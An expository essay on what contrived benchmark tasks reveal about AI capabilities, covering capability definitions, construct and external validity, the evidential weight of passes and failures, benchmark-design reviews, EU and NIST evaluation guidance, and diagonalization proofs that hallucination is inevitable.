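# What contrived benchmark tasks show about the real abilities of AI systems

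## From a test result to a claim about ability

Most of what people know about the abilities of AI systems comes from tests. A benchmark is a set of questions, puzzles or small jobs, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers give to one system after another. Most of the items are constructed tasks, meaning that someone made them for testing rather than taking them from actual work. Critics who object to this artificiality call them contrived. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found complete real-world tasks in fewer than one in ten. People still use the scores to support claims about real work, such as that a system can reason, write software or answer medical questions.

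BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did very well on the standard benchmarks for natural language inference, where the system has to decide whether a conclusion follows from given premises, but its scores did not support a claim about that ability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin recount the case. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues found that three simple rules of thumb about syntax largely explained BERT's success. One was to accept any conclusion that had enough words in common with the premises. That rule would wrongly accept "the judge thanked the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer thanked the judge". When the researchers wrote new examples on which the rules give wrong answers, BERT's performance dropped. The new examples were also test items, but a program that checks a contract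 against its summary would have to handle sentences like them every day. A system that relies on shared words would fail at that job even though it had passed the benchmark that seemed to test for the ability the job requires.

### What it is for a model to be able to do something

We can say that BERT passed the test without having the ability only if ability means something more than the score. Harding and Sharadin base their definition on an idea that philosophers have applied to people since the early twentieth century, that a person is able to do something if she would do it if she tried. On their account, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and they do not claim that a model has intentions.

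On the full definition, a model M is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across the test queries, M succeeds in doing X if the best explanation of its output is that the output serves the end of doing X. "Model" here means only the function that turns a string of text fragments into scores for the next fragment. The prompt, the sampling settings and the surrounding software all count as background conditions. Put simply, a capability is something a system would reliably succeed at if someone set it to the task under suitable conditions.

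Each clause guards against a mistake, and the paper illustrates the mistakes with Kevin, an imaginary judge of antiques who has to tell Ming vases from forgeries. The word "reliably" is needed because Kevin may get one vase right by luck. The phrase "some set of background conditions" is needed because a skilled Kevin may still get several wrong in a dark room. He may also get every one right without that skill, either because he has seen these vases before, with their labels, or because the forgeries happen to be the most worn and he is sorting by wear. BERT did the equivalent of sorting by wear when it relied on a feature that happened to go with the right answers. The clause about the best explanation rules out counting such success as ability.

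Kevin in the dark room illustrates the distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, the lasting ability, and performance, what a person does with it on a given occasion. For AI systems, the counterpart of the lighting is elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, computing budget and attempts that testers give a system to bring out its best performance. Elicitation makes a large difference to scores. Solved examples in the prompt, or an instruction to reason step by step, raise them on many tasks. Mirchandani and colleagues significantly raised language models' scores on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual pattern puzzles, by changing how the software splits the input into pieces. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that testers can underestimate what models can do because of limits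 in how they prompt the models and combine them with other systems.

A tester can partly check whether a model "tried". Suppose it answers 57 when asked for 23 plus 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model whose user has told it to answer 57 to everything gets the original question right but still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24. Researchers run a similar check when they write new versions of benchmark items to catch memorised answers.

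Harding and Sharadin concede that the check has gaps. In translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the tester has nothing harmless to vary. Two different inner procedures can produce identical behaviour. Their method also requires the tester to discard answers that were not attempts, and if only a few remain, the evidence is weak. The definition itself has a harder problem. Suppose developers train a model to refuse so perfectly that no prompt gets hate speech out of it. Most people would say that the model has lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem and point to a possible fix, which is to require that the attempt itself be practically available to the model.

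### Four steps from a score to real use

Two further terms, construct validity and external validity, come from psychology and the social sciences. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, gives the example of LinkedIn, which congratulates players of its puzzle games on being smarter than 95% of chief executives, although speed at sudoku is a poor measure of how smart someone is. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for tasks, settings and users outside the test. Authors differ on how the two terms relate. The *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) puts construct validity under external validity, while Harding and Sharadin treat likeness to the setting of use as one part of construct validity. Keeping the terms separate makes it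 easier to see where an inference went wrong.

An argument from a benchmark score to a claim about ordinary use has four steps:

1. The score reflects success on the task as written.
2. That success reflects the ability the task's author had in mind.
3. The ability carries over to other tasks.
4. It survives the conditions of real use.

Scoring is a common source of error when inferring ability from test results. An item can be marked as a failure because the model's output was unstable on that run, because the wording was ambiguous, or because the program that reads the answers misread one. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats a single failed item as an observation and diagnoses weaknesses only from groups of similar items. In 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, appeared to get worse at a coding task between two updates. Harding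 and Sharadin report that the cause was a superficial change in how it formatted its code, which the scoring rule could not handle.

Construct validity concerns whether success on a test shows the ability it is meant to measure. The usual problem is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without that ability, as with BERT. Another is contamination, which occurs when the training data contains test items or their answers. When Kıcıman and colleagues tested GPT-4's causal reasoning, they found that it had largely memorised a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs. A test can also understate a model's ability. Many benchmarks require answers in JSON, a strict data format, and a model that is bad at JSON can look incapable of many things it could otherwise do. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting separately to distinguish the two skills.

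A real ability may still be narrower than its name suggests. The AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test AI, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that success on it would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. Likewise, tests on Yuan dynasty vases are evidence of an ability to spot Ming forgeries only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. But a narrow ability is sometimes enough. If an auctioneer only hands Kevin vases he has already seen, Kevin can do the job from memory.

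A result that was sound in the laboratory may not hold in use. Before releasing Llama 3, Meta tested whether the model would comply with requests for harmful content. Users can cheaply remove such safeguards by further training, so the *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* concludes that the test was weak evidence about the model's real-world risks. Results about people working with AI also depend on who took part. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a study of one model version, on a narrow task, with participants who already know AI tools well, may not carry over to another model or to beginners. It also lists short artificial tasks among the threats to external validity. A model can also do better in use than its score suggested if users have better tools or prompts than the tester had.

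The doubts about each step compound. If each of the four steps has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴).

### What a pass and a failure are worth

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is evidence for inferring a capability, never a direct measurement of it, and that the inference depends on assumptions most evaluators leave unstated. They recommend borrowing from educational testing, where one family of models gives each question two error rates. The slip rate is the probability that someone with the necessary skills gets the question wrong. The guess rate is the probability that someone without them gets it right, by chance or by a shortcut.

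A likelihood ratio measures how far a single result should change an observer's belief about whether a system has an ability. It is the probability of the result if the system has the ability, divided by the probability of the result if the system lacks it.

Weight of a pass, in favour of ability = (1 − slip) ÷ guess

Weight of a failure, against ability = (1 − guess) ÷ slip

Suppose systems with an ability pass a test 90% of the time, and systems without it pass 30% of the time by using a shortcut. A pass is then three times as likely from a system with the ability (0.9 / 0.3), and a failure is seven times as likely from a system without it (0.7 / 0.1). An observer who starts at even odds should put the chance that the system has the ability at 75% after a pass and 12.5% after a failure. An observer who starts out believing that one system in ten has the ability should put that chance at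 only 25% after a pass.

Suppose the answer format is so awkward that half of the able systems that would have passed now fail, while the shortcut works as often as before. Able systems then pass 45% of the time. A pass now favors ability by only 1.5 to 1, and a failure favors inability by 0.7 to 0.55, or about 1.3 to 1, which is very weak evidence. If the format makes the shortcut fail equally often, a pass still favors ability by 3 to 1, but a failure favors inability by only about 1.5 to 1. To interpret a failure, a reader therefore needs to know how often a capable system would fail the same test, and published scores seldom include that rate.

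By the same arithmetic, better elicitation makes a failure stronger evidence that a system lacks the ability, because it lowers the slip rate. Varying the items in ways that break shortcuts lowers the guess rate, which makes a pass stronger evidence of ability. If the guess rate falls from 30% to 5%, the strength of that evidence rises from 3:1 to 18:1. Without such work, it is hard to conclude that a system *cannot* do something. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, one suitable set of conditions is enough for an ability, so failure under one prompt does not rule out success under another.

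More test items add little evidence if the same shortcut works on all of them. Two passes at 3 to 1 combine to 9 to 1 only if they are independent. Jo and Wilson describe the general problem using classical test theory, the early twentieth-century model behind most averaging of test scores. It treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that averages to zero and is unrelated to ability. They argue that AI systems systematically violate this assumption. Their amended model adds separate terms for the phrasing of the item, the system's settings and the surrounding context. A longer test averages out the random error, but not the effect of a phrasing or setting that shifts the scores on every item in the same direction.

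Failures can also be ambiguous, because an item may require several skills at once. Jo and Wilson give the example of 3 + 4 − 1, which requires both addition and subtraction, so a wrong answer does not show which skill was missing.

### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

Psychologists had this argument long before AI benchmarks existed, because critics dismissed their laboratory experiments as too unlike real life to reveal much about it. Douglas Mook replied in his 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity* that experimenters often don't intend to generalise to the outside world. They may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can happen, even if it rarely does. An effect may even be more impressive because it appears in artificial conditions.

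Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, took the defence further and argued that realism can be a hindrance. In Chow's example, someone sees a wet road and wonders whether it rained or somebody washed the road. Wet streets in the next town closely resemble the wet road, but Chow holds that either explanation accounts for them. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a road, yet they favour rain. McCoy's sentences played the same role in testing BERT, because they were designed so that inference and word-matching would give different answers. On ordinary benchmark items the two mostly give the same answer, so more of those items would not have shown which one BERT was using.

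This is a good argument, and it applies to much of AI testing. If a model reliably does something, even in a contrived setting, and no shortcut explains it, the result disproves the claim that no such model can do it. For some harmful abilities, that may be all one needs to know, since a single set of conditions that brings out the behaviour is already a concern.

Mook's point does not support claims about how much or how often an effect occurs. Inbar (2020), in *Unjustified Generalization*, accepts it when people want to know whether an effect exists, but objects that this is usually not what interests them. His example is stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when they worry about confirming a bad stereotype of their group. Even if the laboratory effect were large and replicated every time, he argues, it would refute only the claim that awareness of a stereotype *never*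 affects performance. It would not show how much of any real gap in test scores the effect explains. The effects appear to shrink as studies become more like real high-stakes testing. Inbar adds that a skilled experimenter who controls every detail can probably find some arrangement that produces a plausible effect. An AI evaluator who picks the items and the prompts has much the same freedom to produce a success or a failure.

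People disagree about how much Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority figure told people to harm someone else, explain behavior outside the laboratory. *The Criteria of Sound Research*, a psychology textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, acknowledges that few people ever face such a situation but says the study still helps explain why such things have happened. Inbar thinks we can learn almost nothing from it about Nazi war criminals, many of whom took part willingly. Both can be partly right. The experiments show that people can obey such orders, but no laboratory session could show how much of a historical crime was due to obedience.

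Estimating how often a system will succeed requires knowing the task distribution, that is, how often each kind of task comes up in the setting of interest. Harding and Sharadin mention a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative and that will mostly see reviews of romantic comedies. If, to use invented numbers, the model is right on 70% of romantic comedies and 95% of everything else, it scores 92.5% on a benchmark where one review in ten is of a romantic comedy, but is right 75% of the time on a website where eight in ten are. The gap comes entirely from the mix of reviews, since the model is the same and the benchmark's items and scoring are sound. Similarly, a failure on a contrived input proves that the system can go wrong, but how often it will do so depends on what its users send it. Mitchell (2012) describes checking whether a laboratory result holds in the field as one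 of the standard replies to doubts about artificial studies.

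## How evaluators choose tasks and defend the choice

As with the film reviews, a benchmark's score depends on the mix of tasks its makers choose. The conclusions the score supports therefore depend on why they chose that mix, and their reasons fall into roughly five kinds.

### Five reasons for picking a task

The simplest reason for choosing a task is that people do it for a living. OpenAI built GDPval (2025) from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and had experienced professionals write tasks based on their own work. If expert graders rate a model's legal brief as highly as a lawyer's, the model can write briefs of that kind when given full instructions. This doesn't show whether it could do the lawyer's job, because part of that job is finding out what the client needs.

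François Chollet based his choice of tasks on a theory of intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that each use a rule the solver should not have met before. A high score supports the claim that a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Someone who rejects Chollet's definition can accept that claim and still deny that the score has much to do with intelligence.

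The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI chose the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (2025) for their difficulty. They collected questions from subject experts and threw out those that leading models could already answer. The exam is therefore useful for comparing models, since a later model that gets the questions right can do something its predecessors could not. But a score of 40% does not mean that a model has 40% of an expert's knowledge, because the makers removed the easier questions.

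Evaluators who worry about misuse choose tasks by working backwards from a harm. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber range The Last Ones is a mock company network on which an attacker has to complete a 32-step break-in. A model that succeeds can carry out that attack against those defences. DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the AI testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses questions and answers to test models on chemistry. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions about work that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Scale tried it on roughly 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. The company wanted to know how much a novice could gain from such a model, but the accuracy figures measure only how often the answers are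 right. Further argument is needed to show how far a novice would get with those answers in a laboratory.

Evaluators often choose tasks because they are readily available. An old AIME exam is free, comes with an answer key, and lets a developer compare a new model with others tested on the same questions. Results on an exam chosen this way support claims about that exam, but broader claims need evidence that its questions resemble the wider set of problems. One difference is that the AIME's arithmetic is easy.

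### What the makers of 445 benchmarks did

A review by Bean and colleagues offers evidence on how often authors give any reason for their choice of tasks. It began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024, or from 2020 for the three language conferences. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what its authors claimed it measured, where its tasks came from, how they were scored and what evidence the authors gave.

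These are judgements, and reviewers did not always agree. On 46 papers that two people coded independently, average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, so differences of a few percentage points below mean little.

Definitions were the first weakness. About 22% of the benchmarks did not define what they measured. Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", which researchers understand in different ways. About 41% of benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition (0.782 × 0.522). The review's raw tally across all entries has 225 contested concepts and 203 agreed ones, so the contested share is best stated as "about half".

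In the same tallies, reviewers judged that the claims in 435 entries stayed within their own definitions, while those in only 18 went beyond them. But the definitions were loose enough to permit broad claims. If "reasoning" means whatever the questions require, for example, no claim about reasoning based on the answers can go beyond that definition.

The review uses "constructed" in a narrow sense, for tasks like reading an invented conversation and working out what each speaker believes. It found that 40.7% of benchmarks used constructed tasks and 28.5% used nothing else. It counts exam-style questions (36.9%) and partly real tasks, such as shopping on a mock website (32.3%), separately, and a benchmark could fall into several classes. People also write exams and build mock websites for testing, so the share of benchmarks with constructed tasks in the ordinary sense is far higher than 40.7%.

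In 39.3% of benchmarks, at least some items came from datasets that were easy to get (all items in 12.3%, some in 27.0%). Targeted sampling, where benchmark makers map out the possible tasks and choose from them deliberately, was used at least in part by 55.2%. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined set of possible tasks. That is low for a field that publishes so many averages, because when items aren't sampled from a defined set, their average has no obvious population to describe.

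Just over half of the articles (53.4%) presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did. Authors met this standard even if they only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. The reviewers also credited 31.2% with a comparison to a more realistic setting, but the codebook shows that most of these (119 entries) were benchmarks the reviewers considered realistic in themselves. Only 23 entries, about one in twenty, compared benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting, for example by comparing answers to medical exam questions with how well a model supports doctors in practice.

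Bean and colleagues reviewed peer-reviewed research up to 2024. They note that they may have missed influential benchmarks that companies release without formal review, and both GDPval and Humanity's Last Exam appeared after the period they covered.

### Eight recommendations, and one of them at work

From the review, Bean and colleagues drew a checklist under eight headings:

1. Define the phenomenon precisely, say what the definition leaves out, and measure any component skills separately.
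2. Measure only that phenomenon, by controlling for other skills that the task happens to need.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of possible tasks, and reword some of them, because models are sensitive to phrasing.
4. When reusing a dataset, report its weaknesses and compare scores on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and holding some items back.
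6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for want of the target ability or for some other reason.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity, from the definition through the choice of tasks to the scoring.

Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist, but they ask benchmark developers to explain the ones they skip. Some items take little work, such as using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks in their review did so. In a summary of the review, they write that without these checks, many apparent wins could be due to chance. On a 200-question test, a model that scores 70% has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so another model's score of 73% is weak evidence that it is better.

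The second recommendation takes more thought, as GSM8K shows. OpenAI researchers released this widely used set of grade-school maths word problems in 2021 to probe informal reasoning. A made-up problem of the same type might ask how many rolls are left if a baker fills 37 trays with 24 rolls each and drops 19 rolls. The reasoning consists of working out that the answer is 37 × 24 − 19. A model that sets up this calculation correctly but multiplies badly might answer 859 instead of 869. Under exact-match scoring it gets no credit, the same as a model that couldn't set up the calculation at all.

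Suppose model A sets up 90% of such problems correctly and gets the arithmetic right in 80% of those, while model B sets up 80% correctly and makes no arithmetic errors. Ignoring lucky errors, A scores 72% and B scores 80%. The benchmark ranks B first at "reasoning" because B is better at arithmetic, even though A reasons better.

GSM8K's makers anticipated this problem and gave their own model a calculator. Other testers may not, in which case scores differ because of the set-up. Bean and colleagues suggest changing the test itself so that the model answers with an expression and the scoring program calculates the result. With the invented figures, A would then lead by 90% to 80%. Reading is harder to separate because every word problem requires it. For this, they propose annotating how much reading and how much logic each problem demands, so that analysts can see which is associated with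 failure.

They consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school maths questions, although models do markedly worse on new questions of the same type, which probably means that contamination has raised the published scores. They are less comfortable with extending the result from maths problems to logical reasoning. NIST explains construct validity with almost the same example, in which people claim that a model can reason mathematically when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering maths problems.

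### What official guidance asks evaluators to show

Governments have begun to define what makes an evaluation defensible. The most detailed commitments are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which concerns the few developers whose models are advanced enough to count as a "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

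Internal validity here means the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. Developers can show it with large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, checks for spurious correlations, and measures that keep test data out of training. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions. To show external validity, developers may document the test environment, how varied it is, and how it differs from the real setting.

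A developer may therefore rely on an artificial test, provided it can account for the artificiality. There is no minimum degree of realism. Construct validity has no heading of its own, although the checks for confounding and spurious correlation cover part of it. A developer could meet every example listed under internal validity and still misidentify what the test measured.

The commitments on elicitation are firmer. Signatories must at least match the skill of people who might misuse the model, and match the tools and software that ordinary users are likely to have. They must also report the tasks, scoring and elicitation to the EU's AI Office, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are few, but they let an official see what the test items look like, which isn't possible from a percentage score.

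According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the voluntary Code was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board, the body of member-state representatives, accept it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The page lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. But under the Code's objectives, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

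The American guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released an initial public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, or AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March and described the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft covers three stages: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Researchers at Princeton University replied that accuracy is a necessary but insufficient objective, and urged NIST to treat reliability as a separate one.

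Other governments have already built on the draft. In July 2026, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, issued the network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which still linked to the initial version of AI 800-2. The new document's advice on construct validity closely resembles Bean and colleagues' checklist and matches it word for word in places. Evaluators should define what they measure, justify its relevance to real applications, and give a rationale for the tasks and the scoring. They should also record whether the benchmark measures the ability directly, has a conceptual connection to it, or predicts some later outcome. If the connection is only conceptual, they have to support it with evidence from use cases, threat models and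 expert knowledge.

On external validity, the Network wants test conditions to approximate real use "rather than highly artificial or contrived scenarios", as far as is practical. That qualification leaves evaluators a lot of discretion, and the same document contains good reasons for them to use it.

### The practical case for constructed tasks

The most pressing of those reasons is that realistic tests take more money and time. Comparing twenty models on real legal work requires clients, lawyers to check the results, and months of waiting, while a test of a thousand written questions with answers can run overnight. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, and the International Network suggests them as a baseline or screening tool alongside human review.

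Repeatability is just as important, because real jobs change from week to week, and a model tested in May would face different work from one tested in September. With a fixed set of items and one scoring rule, the tester can attribute more of the difference in scores to the models. Constructed tasks also let the tester set the difficulty, which is useful because a test that every model passes or every model fails cannot rank them.

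Automatic scoring makes all this practical, and 81.3% of the benchmarks in the Oxford-led review used exact matching for at least some answers. But the International Network warns that automating scoring pushes evaluators towards abilities a machine can easily score, and so towards proxies for what they wanted to know. For example, a machine can count an essay's spelling mistakes more easily than it can judge whether the essay persuades anyone. The Network recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which brings back some of the human work that automation saved.

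New items can also be free of contamination, which work copied from the internet rarely is. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that the key with DualChem was to use questions that no model had seen and to hold the data back. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a broader effort, announced in July 2026, in which outside experts supply datasets and NIST tests models on them without releasing the data for training. The first tasks come from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

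Keeping test items secret protects against contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting them. *Measuring what Matters* could criticise GSM8K in detail because anyone can read its problems. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for openness on these grounds. Each benchmark run records every question and response, but evaluators routinely discard this record once they have the average, even though many faults are visible only there. The paper presents a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to show that sharing is feasible, and it considers the risk of contamination manageable. For tests of dangerous knowledge, though, showing a sample to a regulator, as in the EU Code, looks like the better compromise.

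### The objection to "general" benchmarks

None of these advantages addresses the criticism in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues. The paper objects that researchers had come to treat ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of general progress in vision and in language understanding. Its title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, walks through rooms of oddly sorted objects, and finds that a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

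Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can serve as a general benchmark. Every dataset is finite, and particular people assembled it at a particular time for particular purposes. The tasks in a supposedly general benchmark rarely follow from a systematic account of the ability in question, so nobody can say what the benchmark leaves out or how much the omissions matter. Adding more tasks does not solve this problem. Competition for the top score also draws research towards whatever the benchmark happens to contain. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they want each one to address a specific, well-described task, and they want researchers to rely more on other methods, such as audits and error analysis.

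This criticism is right about breadth, but it applies more strongly to some justifications than to others. Humanity's Last Exam covers many academic subjects, but no number of subjects adds up to "everything", and filtering for difficulty makes the collection even less representative. GDPval is easier to defend because its tasks were chosen from a list of occupations, so critics can see which ones are missing. The criticism largely doesn't apply to ARC, because Chollet's idea of generality concerns how a system copes with novelty. ARC therefore doesn't have to cover all tasks, though its justification depends on his theory being correct.

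One empirical way to defend a single overall score is to show that the items behind it measure something in common. Educational testers expect this of anyone who reports a total as a summary of ability. Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits behind many correlated answers, can check it for AI benchmarks too. If models that do well on one part of a benchmark reliably do well on the others, the total is more than a sum of unrelated results. That would still leave open what the shared trait is and whether it extends to tasks outside the benchmark.

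## Tasks built to defeat a given system in computability proofs

Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models could already answer. A mathematician can go further and define the correct answer to a question as something other than what a given system outputs. Nobody compares models on such tasks. They appear in proofs that no computer program can answer every question correctly, and some writers on AI take these proofs to show that language models will always make things up.

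### A sequence that its predictor always gets wrong

A program might predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s by choosing whichever digit has appeared more often so far, or 0 if the counts are equal. Someone can build a sequence that defeats it by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The counts start equal, so the program predicts 0 and the first digit is 1. The 1s are now ahead, so it predicts 1 and the second digit is 0. The counts are equal again, and the cycle repeats. The sequence is 101010…, and the program gets every digit wrong.

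Most children could continue that sequence. So could a second program that predicts 0 at the start and then always predicts a change from the previous digit. It gets only the first digit wrong. The same method produces the sequence 1111… for the second program, which gets every digit wrong, while the first program gets only the first digit wrong. Each program fails completely on a sequence that the other predicts correctly after one mistake, so the difficulty of the sequences can't explain the failures. The programs fail because whoever writes the sequence sees each prediction before choosing the digit.

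Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved the general result in his 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* For every predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it is wrong at every step. Computable means that some program can write the sequence out digit by digit. The sequence is also hardly more complex than the predictor, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. A program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and flipping each prediction. This takes only a few lines beyond the predictor itself, so the sequence's complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most a fixed constant.

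Making the predictor random does not help. The sequence writer can estimate how likely each prediction is and choose the less likely digit, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss. Unlimited computing time and data do not help either, because Legg already assumes the predictor has both.

But every computable sequence has a predictor that gets it right, namely the program that generates the sequence and reads off the next digit. Even a very simple predictor can succeed on extremely complex sequences. For example, one that always outputs 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complicated its beginning. Legg proves, however, that a predictor able to learn all sequences of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of roughly n or more, so no simple predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

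Few ordinary tasks resemble the one in the proof, where the correct answer depends on the system's own output. The capital of France, for example, is the same whatever a model answers. Some competitive games come close, such as matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player who could simulate each of the opponent's choices would never lose.

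### The diagonal argument applied to language models

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, used this kind of construction to argue that language models can never be free of hallucination, meaning plausible but false output. Ordinary language has no agreed formal definition of truth, so they work in a simplified world where a "ground truth" function f gives exactly one correct output for each input. If h⁽ⁱ⁾ is the model after i training examples, the model hallucinates with respect to f if, for every i, there is at least one input s such that h⁽ⁱ⁾(s) ≠ f(s).

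This definition of hallucination is much broader than the everyday meaning. A model that correctly answered every question anyone will ever type, but was wrong on one string of a million random characters, would still count as hallucinating.

The proof uses diagonalization, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It defines a function by contradicting each system on a list at one point. An invented example with three systems and three yes-or-no questions shows how it works:

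| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| System 1 | no | **yes** | yes |
| System 2 | no | no | **no** |
| "Truth" | no | no | yes |

The bottom row reverses the bold answers along the diagonal, so system 0 is wrong on question 0, system 1 on question 1 and system 2 on question 2. In this example each system is right on the other two questions, but the method does not depend on that and would work just as well if the systems agreed on nearly everything.

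Theorem 1 extends the table to infinitely many systems and inputs. For any collection of models that a program can list, there is a computable truth function that every model in the collection gets wrong on at least one input. Xu and colleagues give each stage of each model's training its own row, so further training only moves a model to another row, which the truth function also contradicts. All existing language models belong to such a collection, since each does a limited amount of computation for an input of a given length.

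Theorem 2 extends the result from one error per system to infinitely many. The right answer to input i must now differ from the outputs of all the systems from 0 to i. System 0 is therefore wrong on every input, and system 20 is wrong on every input from number 20 onwards. This requires many possible answers, because the right answer to input 100 must differ from up to 101 different outputs.

With yes-or-no questions, the proof has to contradict one system at a time and keep returning to each one. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) attempt this in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, but their printed proof selects the system for input k with the formula k mod (k + 1). That always equals k, so the proof contradicts each system only once. The theorem can still be proved by taking the systems in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on.

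Theorem 3 applies the result to any single computable model by treating it as a list with one entry. For every model there is a truth function that defeats it, but different models may need different functions. Since the function is computable, some program gets every answer right. Xu and colleagues also prove that for any collection of computable functions that a program can list, there is a model that can learn each of them without error from a finite number of examples.

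"Hallucination is Inevitable" also argues that hallucination is inevitable in the real world because the formal world is part of it. This is right for a model that has to learn any computable function, but it does not follow for a model that answers questions about tax law or French grammar, because the proof does not show that the correct answers in those subjects form one of the functions that defeat the model.

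Mohsin and colleagues offer a better candidate in the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Any model that always answers will therefore be wrong on infinitely many programs. If it were wrong on only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would give a program that solves the halting problem. Unlike the diagonal function, this task is the same for every system, and nobody designed it to contradict a particular one. Mohsin and colleagues add that users do ask whether a loop will terminate, so these are "not contrived examples".

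When people ask whether a loop will end, they ask about one particular loop, and the question has a correct yes-or-no answer. Turing's theorem shows that no single method works for all programs, but it doesn't show that the answer for a particular loop is hard to find. The only way to learn how often the available methods fail on programs that people write is to test them on such programs.

These proofs don't show that outside help is useless. Xu and colleagues say that their third theorem no longer applies when a model receives information about the truth from elsewhere, such as a database. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, turn this into a theorem by treating retrieval, in which a model looks things up, as an "oracle" that returns the correct answer, which eliminates error by definition. But a search engine is not such an oracle, and a model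 connected to a calculator is still a computable system with its own row in the table.

### What the accompanying experiments tested

Xu and colleagues also tested five models between December 2023 and May 2024: Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4. One task was to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. A model passed if at least one of three attempts contained all the strings and no others. Llama 2 failed from length 3 onwards, Llama 3 from length 4, and GPT-3.5 from length 6. Both versions of GPT-4 passed up to length 6 but failed at length 7. With three letters, the newer GPT-4 listed all 243 strings of length 5 when the letters were a, b and c, but failed when they were x, y and z.

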